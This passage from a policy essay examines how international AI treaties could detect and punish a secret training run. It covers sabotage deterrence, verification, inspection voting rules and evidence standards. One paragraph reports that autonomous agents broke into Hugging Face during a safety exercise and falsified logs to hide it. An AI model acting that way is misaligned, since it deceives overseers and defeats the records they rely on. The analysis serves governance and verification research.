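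### Hidden and hardened projects

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that states may not see enough of each other's work for MAIM to work. MAIM assumes that major powers closely track their rivals' AI projects. States that can't may attack harmless projects and miss dangerous ones. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that stability would require each side to have enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them.

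Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, so a capable intelligence service can get in. Governments could later add location checks on chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres.

Arland would therefore probably find a big data centre. Learning what runs inside is harder, and a more efficient training method gives off no extra heat that would reveal it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Auditors could then see research that satellites can't detect, but only at companies the two governments had told them about.

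Companies can also make themselves harder to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other interference, MAIM would be left with only the last step of its ladder, the threat of missiles, and would be dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. If a rival hardens anyway, refuses transparency and is not deterred by the first rounds of sabotage, they would take that as proof of "belligerent intentions" and consider harsher steps justified. But an AI company may also improve its security for ordinary reasons, such as keeping criminals from stealing its models, and some of the treaty proposals discussed below would make security audits compulsory. Other states could then see a legally required defence against hackers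 as a warning sign, and Arland would have to work out whether a rival's new security measures were routine or belligerent.

### Does losing the project deter anyone?

Rehman and colleagues raise another problem, which Abecassis shares. A state loses its AI project whether it halts the project or carries on and suffers sabotage. If the losses are about the same, the state has little reason to halt, since it might escape sabotage by carrying on.

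A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let V be the value Borland places on finishing, p the chance that sabotage stops it, and c whatever sabotage costs Borland beyond the project itself. Counting a voluntary halt as zero, Borland gains by racing whenever

(1 − p) × V > p × c

Suppose V is 100 and sabotage works nine times in ten. If c is zero, racing is worth 10 on average, so Borland races even though it will probably fail. Arland can deter it only by raising c above about 11, or above about 111 if V is 1,000. These figures are invented, but MAIM itself assumes that superintelligence would be an enormous prize, which implies a large V.

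A government that halts voluntarily keeps its data centre and can use the chips for something else, while one whose data centre Arland bombs loses both. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and would face further escalation. They also argue that MAIM is useful even where it fails to deter, because threats aimed at the riskiest methods might steer a racing state towards safer ones, and sabotage would slow it down. The proposal can therefore delay a state that it doesn't deter, but this requires carrying out attacks, not just threatening them.

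For a government that shared the MIRI drafters' fears, V would be below zero.

### Shared off-switches

Multi-Sovereign MAIM, a 2026 extension, would add a milder step between the spying and the sabotage. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would concentrate most frontier computing power in a few facilities, where both the organisation and individual member states could monitor the work and halt anything dangerous. Their options would range from collective off-switches to intervention by a single state in extreme cases.

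States would keep their own power to intervene partly as a check on the organisation, which would otherwise control most of the world's most powerful computers. The organisation's decision-making would at first follow that of the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority in the 1950s.

If Borland's run had taken place in one of these facilities, members could have stopped it on the day they became suspicious. If they had been wrong, they could have switched the chips back on, and Borland would have lost a few days of work.

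The difficulty is deciding how many states must agree before anyone can use the switch. Suppose ten states each have an independent 5% chance of halting a facility by mistake in a given year. If any of them can act alone, the chance of at least one false halt is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If all ten must agree, false halts become very rare, but a single state friendly to the operator can block a justified one.

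Like the MIRI draft's shutdown rule, the switches wouldn't affect an undeclared site such as the smelter. The United States and China would also have to move their most valuable computers into buildings that rivals could turn off, and they would probably be less willing to agree to that than to a limit on training.

### Proposals that start from a number

Treaty proposals usually rely on a training compute threshold rather than a rival's sense of alarm. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found thresholds that differed by as much as a factor of 10,000. The last column of the table below shows when the training run in Borland would cross each threshold, assuming it used 10,000 H100 chips at half their peak speed.

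| Proposal | Threshold, in operations | When Borland crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's compute-cap treaty (2023) | 10^21 | After 3 minutes |
| Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation | 10^23 | After 6 hours |
| Trager and colleagues' certification scheme (2023) | 10^24 | After 56 hours |
| PauseAI's proposal (2024) | 10^25 | After 23 days |

By day 21, when the informant came forward, Borland would have broken the first three limits but not the fourth. A high threshold spares many ordinary companies, but it can leave an accuser with no violation to report until the run is well under way.

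Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's proposed compute-cap treaty, written for the United Nations, would create an international organisation for monitoring, enforcement and research. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. The treaty is an early version that leaves the details of enforcement to later talks, so it has a trigger for enforcement and a body to carry it out, but no agreed sequence of responses. *A Narrow Path* (2024), which Miotti wrote with three others for the campaign group ControlAI, also favours measuring training compute, because officials can monitor it more easily than model size.

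Some of these schemes allow only an international body to do work above a higher threshold. Miotti and Wasil would reserve training above 10^24 operations for a multinational consortium. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would move development above a "tolerable" level of risk to an international joint laboratory, and prohibit anything above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards exist. A government that wants a powerful model could then lawfully get a share in one, which may reduce the temptation to cheat.

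Other researchers think treaties of this kind are not feasible for now. According to Scholefield and colleagues, they cite economic and geopolitical competition, the different approaches of the United States, China and the European Union, and how long agreements take to negotiate and ratify. They would instead build on existing bodies and voluntary standards, which further postpones the question of enforcement.

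### Safety institutes that can call for a pause

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would allow large training runs as long as the risk stays acceptable. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set a compute threshold and revise it over time. They would test each model above the threshold at intervals during development, with access to at least some of its inner workings. Accredited auditors would check the developer's security and management. The treaty includes no exemption for an international laboratory.

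If the institutes determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the states must ensure that its development pauses. The first coercive step therefore comes very early, since it requires neither proof of a breach nor an arbitrator's ruling.

The recommendations contain two different tests, however. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the duty to pause begins when they determine that it does. An institute could easily be unable to establish either. Scholefield and colleagues describe model testing as an immature science, and the UK's institute has stated that its tests can't certify a system as safe. Doubt would stop the run under the first test, but under the second the run would continue until someone resolved the doubt.

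Which country's institute decides also matters, because security rules may let an institute run the deepest tests only on models from its own country. Other governments would then have to accept results they can't reproduce. In a dispute between the United States and China, each would in effect be the first to judge its own companies. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

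The treaty would allow routine and challenge inspections, and Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could carry them out to reduce suspicion between states. But governments bear the final responsibility for enforcement, including any pause, so the recommendations work best when a reckless company is in a country whose government follows the rules. If a country's institute orders a pause and its government ignores the order, the recommendations provide no sanctions, arbitration or rules on what other states may do.

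### Blacklists and closed markets

*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, September 2026) calls for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, doubts that the United States and China will soon sign a binding treaty on the pace of AI. He proposes something governments could set up within months.

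Trager (2026), *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* ("How to slow the AI race"), describes a body that would set safety standards for member states to write into their own rules. The standards could ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside testing, and allow AI to build its own successors only under strict supervision and with a way to stop it. The body would certify countries that meet the standards and flag those that don't. Members would then trade AI technology only with countries that qualify. The essay appeared in Foreign Affairs on 3 December and is cited here in its Greek translation.

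The model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. FATF assesses whether a country's laws and regulators stop illicit finance, but doesn't inspect banks itself. It puts countries that fall short on a grey list or, in worse cases, a black list. Members must scrutinise transactions with blacklisted countries more closely. A bank that fails to do this risks billions in fines and the loss of the relationships it needs to clear dollars, so many banks stop doing business in those countries.

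A May essay in Fortune (2026) had already argued for this model over nuclear arms control. Its reason was that nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable facilities, whereas private companies build advanced AI on commercial infrastructure around the world.

The FATF's lists are attractive as an enforcement model because listing a country leads to a penalty without a council having to vote for sanctions against each offender. Frightened banks impose most of the penalty themselves. Trager considers the FATF highly effective and notes that it has grown from 16 members to 40, with about 200 jurisdictions now committed to its standards. Those figures show that governments want to stay off the lists, but not how much money laundering has stopped.

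For AI, members could refuse to import products whose supply chains run through badly regulated countries, and refuse to export what those countries need. The Netherlands could withhold its lithography machines, which print the circuits on advanced chips. Germany could withhold optical equipment, South Korea memory, and Japan and Taiwan chipmaking materials. This would let several smaller countries pressure both superpowers, which they cannot do under the MIRI draft's two-member Council. As with American chips, though, the threat would have little effect on China unless certification gave it new access.

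Trager argues that compliance would be easy to check because laws are public. The body could find out whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents by reading its statutes and executive orders, without sending inspectors to California. But to check whether a government applies its laws, the body would rely on data from computing providers and information from the leading developers.

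Borland could evade this scheme by passing excellent laws, earning its certificate and still running the secret data centre, which is disguised as a smelter and so wouldn't file reports as a computing provider. Even if members found out, they would be withholding new chips from a country that already had the 10,000 it needed. The standards body is better suited to careless governments than to dishonest ones, which is still useful because many dangerous projects may come from careless ones.

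In an earlier version, which Trager and colleagues published in 2023, an International AI Organisation would certify states only if they restricted trade with uncertified ones. A country therefore couldn't enjoy the benefits of membership and leave the sanctions to others. To support using trade, Scholefield and colleagues cite research by Steven Hoffman and others, who found that treaties worked better when they concerned trade or finance and included enforcement mechanisms. Some of that effect may arise because states often want to keep their trade promises anyway.

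Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr would apply pressure to companies. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their argument that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, could open their combined markets only to firms that accept testing before release and independent audits. The sequence is short, since a firm that fails to meet the requirements loses its customers in those countries. This sanction would not affect a secret military project, which has no customers.

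### Agents that refuse

The proposals so far respond to a breach or to the fear of one. *Treaty-Following AI* describes how states could prevent some breaches by deploying AI agents that loyally follow instructions unless doing so would violate a designated treaty. The treaty's text would be one of the limits on the agent's conduct, much like the written principles that companies already train models to follow.

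Suppose a Borland official tells an AI agent to spread a training run across 10,000 undeclared chips. The agent checks the request against the treaty, sees that the run is prohibited and declines, so Arland never has to complain. If states increasingly do their work through agents, this could cover much of what treaties regulate, including export controls and the conduct of military systems.

The agent's refusal depends on what it knows about the run. The official could describe the run as a weather simulation, or split it into small jobs and give each to a different agent. Borland could also use human engineers, or an agent without the restriction, so Arland would still need to verify which agents Borland was using. The proposal focuses on agents that states deploy and sets aside those of private companies, which currently do most of the frontier training.

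*Treaty-Following AI* considers two ways to decide what a treaty means. AI agents could apply the ordinary rules of interpretation in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or states could write special rules and set up arbitral or adjudicatory bodies. The paper favors a reading of the law on state responsibility that would make a state answerable for what its agents do, so the state couldn't dismiss a violation as the software's mistake.

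The idea also affects exceptions. If Arland invoked the MIRI draft's emergency clause and ordered its own agents to disable the smelter, an agent bound by that treaty would have to judge whether the evidence was credible and the attack necessary. The draft otherwise leaves those questions to Arland. The agent might refuse the order, and governments would have to decide before signing whether they wanted to allow that. Judging from history, I suspect most would keep a human with the power to overrule the agent.

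### Arbitration first, and bad faith

None of MAIM, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty and the MIRI draft puts arbitration first or contains an express bad-faith exception. They deal with a dishonest party in other ways. The MIRI draft lets a party skip milder measures in an emergency. This exception depends on time and not on the other side's honesty, so it could apply to an honest state with a fast training run and might not apply to a dishonest state with a slow one.

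MAIM comes closest to a bad-faith rule, because Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a rival's hardening and refusals as proof of hostile intent. But the state that wants to escalate judges the rival's intent itself, and it is free to escalate even without finding hostile intent.

The table compares the main proposals by what starts the response and how far a state may depart from the sequence.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What follows | What a state may skip |
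|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Suspected breach of the limits on training, chips or research | The Council; for force, the state that acts | Complaint, inspection and ruling; separately, sanctions and force | Milder measures, in an emergency |
| MAIM | A project that a rival sees as an imminent threat, especially an intelligence recursion | Each rival state | Covert sabotage, open cyberattack, physical attack | Anything, as no rule binds it |
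| Multi-Sovereign MAIM | Dangerous activity at a monitored facility | The compute organisation and individual states | Off-switches, then intervention | Collective action, in extreme cases |
| Compute-cap treaty (2023) | Training above the limit | An international organisation | Left to later talks | Left to later talks |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Training above a threshold, then a finding of unacceptable risk | Safety institutes | Audits, then a pause that states enforce | No stated exception |
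| Trager's standards body | A country's rules fall short of the standards | The standards body; members enforce | Public listing, then refusal to trade in AI technology | No inspection or court ruling comes first |
| LaForge and Orr's market rule | A company doesn't meet safety requirements | The participating governments | Loss of access to their markets | No fixed sequence |
| *Treaty-Following AI* | An instruction that would violate the treaty | The AI agent, under agreed rules of interpretation | The agent refuses | Depends on the treaty's own exceptions |

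## Where does monitoring belong in the order, and can it settle a dispute in time?

Monitoring has to begin before the first complaint and continue after the last penalty, so it has no single place in the order. It can settle a dispute in time if the violator still has to build a data centre, which takes months. If the chips are already running in an undeclared building, the model may be finished before anyone can prove a violation.

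### Before, during and after a dispute

The MIRI draft requires a lot of routine monitoring. Each party registers its large chip clusters, updates the register every 90 days and gives two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors, cameras and power meters can monitor the declared sites. Scher and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and keeps over 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. A complaint would often start with a discrepancy in the routine data, such as 10,000 chips that left one register and never appeared in another.

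Once Arland has complained, the same records become evidence. The operator of a data centre declares what jobs its chips have run, and inspectors can rerun some of them to see whether the results match. But the operator's logs may be false even if the operator is honest. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to conceal the break-in by falsifying logs.

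*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The record is only raw evidence of what the chips did, so someone still has to check that it matches the work the operator declared and that the agreement allowed that work.

Monitoring can also be a penalty, and extra monitoring is among the mildest that the MIRI draft's Council can impose. Unlike most penalties, it does some good even when the Council is wrong, because it gives an innocent Borland a chance to clear its name, while sanctions would only cost it money. The technical staff can also limit the speed of the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster connections than running a finished one, so Borland could keep its chatbots online but would struggle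 to train a successor.

This penalty does little about a secret site, though. A guilty Borland could welcome cameras at its ten declared data centres while continuing the violation at an undeclared eleventh. And if extra monitoring becomes known as a punishment, honest governments may stop volunteering for it, since accepting it would look like a confession.

### Who can stop an inspection?

The MIRI draft requires consensus for a challenge inspection, whereas under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all Executive Council members vote against it within 12 hours. The council may stop an inspection only because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote.

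That council has 41 members, and stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, so the inspection goes ahead if eleven members abstain or are absent. In the MIRI draft's two-member Council, either member can prevent an inspection by doing nothing.

The default also determines how much Arland has to reveal. To win a consensus, it must persuade every member that its suspicion is sound, which may mean showing them its intelligence. Under the Convention's rule, it only has to avoid looking frivolous to most of the council. A state that turns away inspectors under the Convention breaks the treaty, but a Council member that vetoes an inspection under the MIRI draft is using a right, so Arland would learn less from the veto and would have a weaker case for punishing it.

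The Convention is slower once the decision is made. It gives the host up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them inside the site's perimeter, while the MIRI draft gives it 24 hours after the Council's call. For the smelter, an inspection that Borland couldn't veto would probably be worth the extra days.

Yet no government requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years. After Syria joined in 2013, many governments accused it of keeping and using chemical weapons, but the Convention's inspectorate investigated through special missions instead. The usual explanations are political. A formal accusation can damage relations and prompt one in return. An inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and seems to clear the accused, even though the accused may have moved the evidence before inspectors arrived. The accuser may also fear exposing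 its sources, and asking privately carries less political risk.

An AI agreement that copied the Convention's voting rule would therefore remove the veto, but governments would still be reluctant to request inspections. Arms control partly remedies this by making some inspections routine. Scher and colleagues note that the 1991 START I treaty on nuclear missiles led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Those inspections ran on quotas, which a government could use without accusing anyone. Drafters could let each party use some of the MIRI draft's 20 inspections a year without giving a reason. A visit to the smelter would then be much less insulting, though Borland would still worry about spies.

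### The timing condition

In symbols, the earlier inequality compares the time for detection (D), the steps (S) and the final response's effect (E) with the breakout time (B):

D + S + E < B

Construction can lengthen B by months. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI. According to these, the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre took around four months, and the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale one would take 12 months. Finke uses the shorter time to argue for a four-month notice period for withdrawal, so that the other parties could respond before a newcomer caught up.

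In the table below, Borland wants a model that would take 90 days to train on 10,000 H100 chips with current methods. In one case it has to build the data centre first. In the other it already has the chips in the smelter, and better algorithms have cut the training to 30 days. The times for an explanation and for access come from the MIRI draft, the construction time comes from Finke, and the rest are invented.

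| Days | New data centre | Chips already in the smelter |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 120 | 0 |
| Training | 90 | 30 |
| **Breakout time (B)** | **210** | **30** |
| Detection (D) | 60 | 21 |
| Borland explains | 5 | 5 |
| The Council votes | 1 | 1 |
| Borland opens the building | 1 | 1 |
| Inspection and report | 14 | 14 |
| Ruling | 14 | 14 |
| Borland shuts down under threat of sanctions (E) | 7 | 7 |
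| **D + S + E** | **102** | **63** |
| Result | Passes by 108 days | Fails by 33 days |

If Borland is building a new data centre, the enforcement ladder reaches its last step before Borland switches on any chips. If a gigawatt site took 12 months to build, Arland could spend most of that year arguing its case and still be in time.

Sixty days into construction, however, the inspectors may find only concrete and transformers, and the MIRI draft limits undeclared chips, not empty buildings. The sensible response then would be to put cameras in the building and wait for the chips to arrive. The example also assumes that Borland gives in within a week. If the penalty were a chip embargo that took six months to hurt, the total would be about 275 days, and even the new data centre would be finished by then.

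In the smelter case, skipping steps would barely help. Breakout takes 30 days, detection takes 21 and shutdown takes 7, which leaves 2 days for everything else. If Arland skipped the letter, the Council could vote and Borland could admit the inspectors, but they would have no time to inspect the site. Arland would have to find the site sooner or use a response that worked faster than sanctions. At declared sites, the draft's shutdown rule avoids most of this delay.

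### Better algorithms shorten the time

Without the improvement in algorithms, the smelter would also pass, since 63 days is less than 90. The pace of algorithmic progress therefore matters to the design of the ladder.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that these include models that set new performance records, and that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress. Borland's 10,000 chips, running at half their peak speed, would take 234 days to perform 10^26 operations. A site of that size is therefore now close to what a leading company uses.

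In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for most proposed treaties based on computing power, and another commenter inferred that covert projects would be easier and a pause correspondingly shorter. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much computing power the more dangerous capabilities require. The claim covers only "most" Claude models, and Nesov guesses that the strongest used more. If one of those took 3 × 10^26 operations and the improvements of 2026 cut the computation needed about threefold, as Nesov roughly estimates, reproducing it would still take 10^26 operations. On that estimate, Borland's breakout time would be almost eight months, which would be long enough for the enforcement ladder to work.

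The table's 30-day run uses the same threefold saving. If that saving recurred every year, it would affect detection as seriously as training time. Borland could keep to a 90-day run and use fewer chips instead, about 3,300 after one year and 1,100 after two. Scher and colleagues think a site with 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy to find, but that it is unclear how easy this is with 1,000 chips and that it may become quite difficult below 100. Algorithmic progress can therefore shorten B, lengthen D, or do some of each, which is the main practical reason for the MIRI draft's ban on research into more efficient training.

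A compute threshold can also become outdated while the treaty is in force. The Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* (IT之家) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as warning that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss some capable models. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June. Borland would cross 10^25 after 23 days, so Arland could report a violation about seven months earlier under that threshold.

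### What can anyone verify today?

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that states could verify many agreements without speculative new technology, even under pessimistic assumptions. Existing hardware would be enough for some agreements, while others would need major investment in new equipment.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, is the newest paper on the two main rivals and is more cautious about what is ready. It discusses how to turn broad aims into claims that someone can check, and describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. At the smelter, oversight might mean inspectors with access to staff and records, proof might mean a cryptographic demonstration of which program ran, and infrastructure might mean a recorder on the network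 cables. These mechanisms vary in maturity, and Shih and colleagues conclude that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing. Arland and Borland therefore couldn't simply install them when a dispute began.

The table combines the available evidence on the questions that a dispute would raise.

| Question | Can anyone settle it in December 2026? |
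|---|---|
| Does Borland have a secret site with 100,000 chips? | Very probably, within days or weeks |
| Does it have one with 10,000 chips? | Probably, but the evidence is thin |
| Does it have one with 1,000 chips or fewer? | Unclear |
| How many chips are in a building that inspectors can enter? | Yes, they can count them |
| Did those chips train a new model? | Sometimes, with good records and enough access |
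| Did an existing model carry out forbidden research? | Not reliably |

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) acknowledges that the second row's figure of 10,000 chips rests on a single analysis of open sources. That analysis shows that detection is possible at that size, but doesn't establish the smallest site that anyone could find. The paper also says that researchers have not studied deliberate concealment enough. Hiding 10,000 H100s in a working aluminium smelter, for example, would barely change its electricity use, because the chips and their cooling would need perhaps 14 megawatts and smelters commonly draw hundreds.

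The fifth row is hard because an inspector can't see what a running server is computing by looking at it. Chips that report on themselves would help, but Scher and colleagues think that mechanisms able to resist a competent state are two to five years away. Less secure versions might take only months. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine checks that could be in place in about a year. These would establish whether exported chips are where they should be, whether the buyer is legitimate and whether anyone is using the chips for a prohibited purpose. The checks are meant for American export controls but could also help monitor an international agreement.

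The last row may matter most as AI takes over more AI research, because a company could make forbidden progress by running a model it trained legally. Scher and colleagues say that verifying what a finished model is used for is much harder than detecting the training of a new one, and that it may become impossible if capabilities keep advancing before an agreement starts.

Accurate measurements may not settle a dispute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies accept common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. According to Radar Digital's account of Kaplan's reply, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, because later training improved them. The companies also measure loss on different data. If a treaty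 used loss as its limit, Borland could report its figure truthfully and still have a much more capable model than Arland expected. Anthropic would instead combine tests of the finished model with evidence on how far AI is helping to build its successors, and give independent evaluators access to the companies' work. This approach is closer to what governments care about, but it leaves much more to judgment.

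The research also tends to stop at detection, before an enforcement ladder begins. *How to Catch a GPU*, for example, doesn't specify what should follow once a violation is detected. On 28 July leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Better tools would shorten D and make rulings more reliable, but they wouldn't get a council to vote.

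### How sure should Arland be?

An inspection that turns out to be unnecessary costs a few days and some embarrassment, so Arland can reasonably ask for one on fairly weak evidence. An air strike needs much stronger evidence. Let p be the probability that Borland is guilty, G the good that a step does against a guilty state, and H the harm it does to an innocent one. The step is worth taking when p × G > (1 − p) × H, or

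p > H / (G + H)

G should count only what the step achieves beyond the next milder one. If an inspection would probably stop the run anyway, a strike adds little.

| Step | Good if guilty (G) | Harm if innocent (H) | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Sanctions | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Force | 20 | 400 | 95% |

In the earlier example of 1,000 industrial sites, which uses invented numbers, 28% of flagged sites were guilty, which justifies an inspection and nothing more. Of the sites still under suspicion after the inspections, 94% were guilty. That is more than enough to justify sanctions but slightly too low to justify force.

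Refusing an inspection is also evidence of guilt, but its strength depends on how often innocent states refuse. Suppose guilty states refuse 80% of the time and innocent ones, protecting military or commercial secrets, refuse 20% of the time. A refusal then raises the probability of guilt from 28% to 61%, enough for sanctions. If innocent states refuse as often as guilty ones, Arland learns nothing from a refusal, which is another reason to avoid a rule under which vetoes become routine.

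The MIRI draft doesn't grade its evidence in this way. It requires "credible information" for an inspection and "credible evidence" for force, but it defines neither term and sets no standard for a ruling or for sanctions. A lawyer could argue that evidence means more than information, but the difference in wording is very small given how much more serious force is than an inspection.

The drafters might reply that the table understates what is at stake. If a finished superintelligence would kill everyone, G for force might be 4,000 instead of 20. The probability needed would then fall to 9%, and Arland could bomb on the basis of a satellite flag. The formula is correct here, so governments with different fears will never agree on what "credible" means unless the treaty defines it. The same result should lead governments to invest in quick inspections, because even one that frightened would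 rather take two days to find out than bomb 49 innocent sites to hit 19 guilty ones.

The International Court of Justice requires "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, a much higher standard than 9%. In the *Oil Platforms* case, the United States defended its attacks on Iranian platforms partly by blaming Iran for a mine that had damaged an American warship in 1988. Other mines in the area carried serial numbers matching those of known Iranian mines. In 2003 the court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and ruled that the attacks were not lawful self-defence. Arland's heat readings and single informant would be weaker evidence than the matching serial numbers.

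The court is less strict about proof when the accused controls the evidence. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, about British warships that hit mines in Albanian waters, it accepted that a victim state often can't get direct proof from another state's territory and may rely more on inference. Arland could make the same argument about a locked smelter, particularly if Borland had refused an inspection.

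### Evidence that Arland can't show

Arland's best evidence comes from the informant, whom it can't name without putting them in danger. It may also have intercepted messages that would reveal which of Borland's phones it can tap, or a report that an ally has forbidden it to share. An intelligence service may be most reluctant to show a tribunal its strongest evidence.

Secret intelligence is best used to decide where to send inspectors. They can then count the chips themselves, and the tribunal can judge the count without hearing about the informant. The International Atomic Energy Agency relied on members' intelligence in this way when it sought a special inspection in North Korea. But this works only if an inspection can start without a full public case, as it can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If inspections require consensus, the accusing state has to disclose the secret evidence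 that the inspection was meant to replace.

Another option is to let a trusted body see everything but publish only its conclusions. A recent commercial example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, had unusually deep access to Anthropic, which then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material. A treaty inspectorate could adopt the same rule, so that the tribunal would at least know how much of the case it couldn't see. But METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A tribunal that read only the conclusion couldn't choose between them, and Borland would be unable to answer it.

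Cryptography helps the accused more than the accuser. Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result without revealing the data. Borland could use them to show that a declared training run stayed under the limit while keeping its model secret. They wouldn't let Borland show that it had no other chips, or help Arland prove what its informant said.

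The MIRI draft makes the informant's position worse. Article X requires the technical staff to protect whistleblowers' identities and disclose them only when strictly necessary, but the same staff must pass everything they receive to the United States and China. If the informant works at a secret American or Chinese site, a report to the technical staff could reach the government that runs the site. Drafters could fix this with an exception for whistleblowers' names. Without it, an engineer at such a site would be safer telling a rival's intelligence service, and the tribunal might never hear the evidence.

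## Why start with mild measures, and when is that a mistake?

An accuser that must keep its best evidence secret will often have to act on a suspicion it can't prove. Mild first steps suit this situation because a question or an inspection does little harm to an innocent state and may settle the matter. They work best when the suspect may have made a mistake, the damage is repairable, and the two sides expect to deal with each other for years. They are a poor choice when a single violation could leave no one able to stop or punish the violator.

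### Persuasion with a penalty behind it

The best-known case for starting low comes from the regulation of companies. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) drew on fieldwork in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies to describe an enforcement pyramid. An inspector first tries to persuade a firm to fix a problem. If the firm refuses, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a fine, prosecutes, suspends the firm's licence and finally revokes it. The regulator relents once the firm complies. The pyramid is widest at the bottom because persuasion should settle most cases.

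On this account, persuasion works better when everyone knows that severe penalties can follow. Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War, concluded that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey too, but only if the threat to punish the dishonest 5% was credible. Those figures were only his impression, but they show why a regulator would want to start with mild measures and keep severe ones available.

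Punishing first is expensive, and a mining inspectorate that prosecutes everyone spends more time in court than inspecting mines. Managers who meant to comply feel insulted, and whole industries learn to look for loopholes. Staff also tell friendly inspectors more. Ayres and Braithwaite report that inspections of American and Australian nursing homes rarely took place without a useful tip from a member of staff. An AI inspectorate would depend on engineers in much the same way.

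A regulator whose only sanction is very severe is in a weak position. If it can punish a television station only by taking it off the air, it will hardly ever do so, and the stations know it. Ayres and Braithwaite compare such a regulator to a country with nuclear weapons but no conventional forces. An accuser in a superpower dispute under the MIRI draft has much the same problem.

Unlike a company fined by a regulator, a state can impose penalties of its own in return. A violent last step may also support the milder steps less than the pyramid implies. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* cites work by Erica Chenoweth and colleagues, who found that nonviolent campaigns against governments succeeded twice as often as armed ones. Adding a violent wing made a disciplined nonviolent campaign less effective. Resisting a regime differs from enforcing a treaty, but the finding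 undercuts the assumption that a more frightening threat always makes persuasion easier.

### Fines for manure and unbranded horses

Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel Prize for her work on shared resources, found a similar pattern among people who had to police one another. In 1990 she listed eight features of groups that had long managed a common resource. One was graduated sanctions, which rise with the number or seriousness of a person's offences. In the Dutch common of Raalterwoold in 1806, for example, anyone caught collecting manure paid 2 guilders for the first offence, 6 for the second, and 12 for each one after that.

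*Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) found that graduated sanctions were rarer than Ostrom's list suggests. The study coded the rules of 24 historical commons, some of which lasted for centuries. Fewer than half of the rules in the Netherlands and Spain carried any sanction, compared with 79% in England. The share of graduated sanctions was 7% in the Netherlands, 1% in Spain and zero in England. But the archives record only formal sanctions, so they would not include a quiet word from a neighbour, which was probably the mildest step of all.

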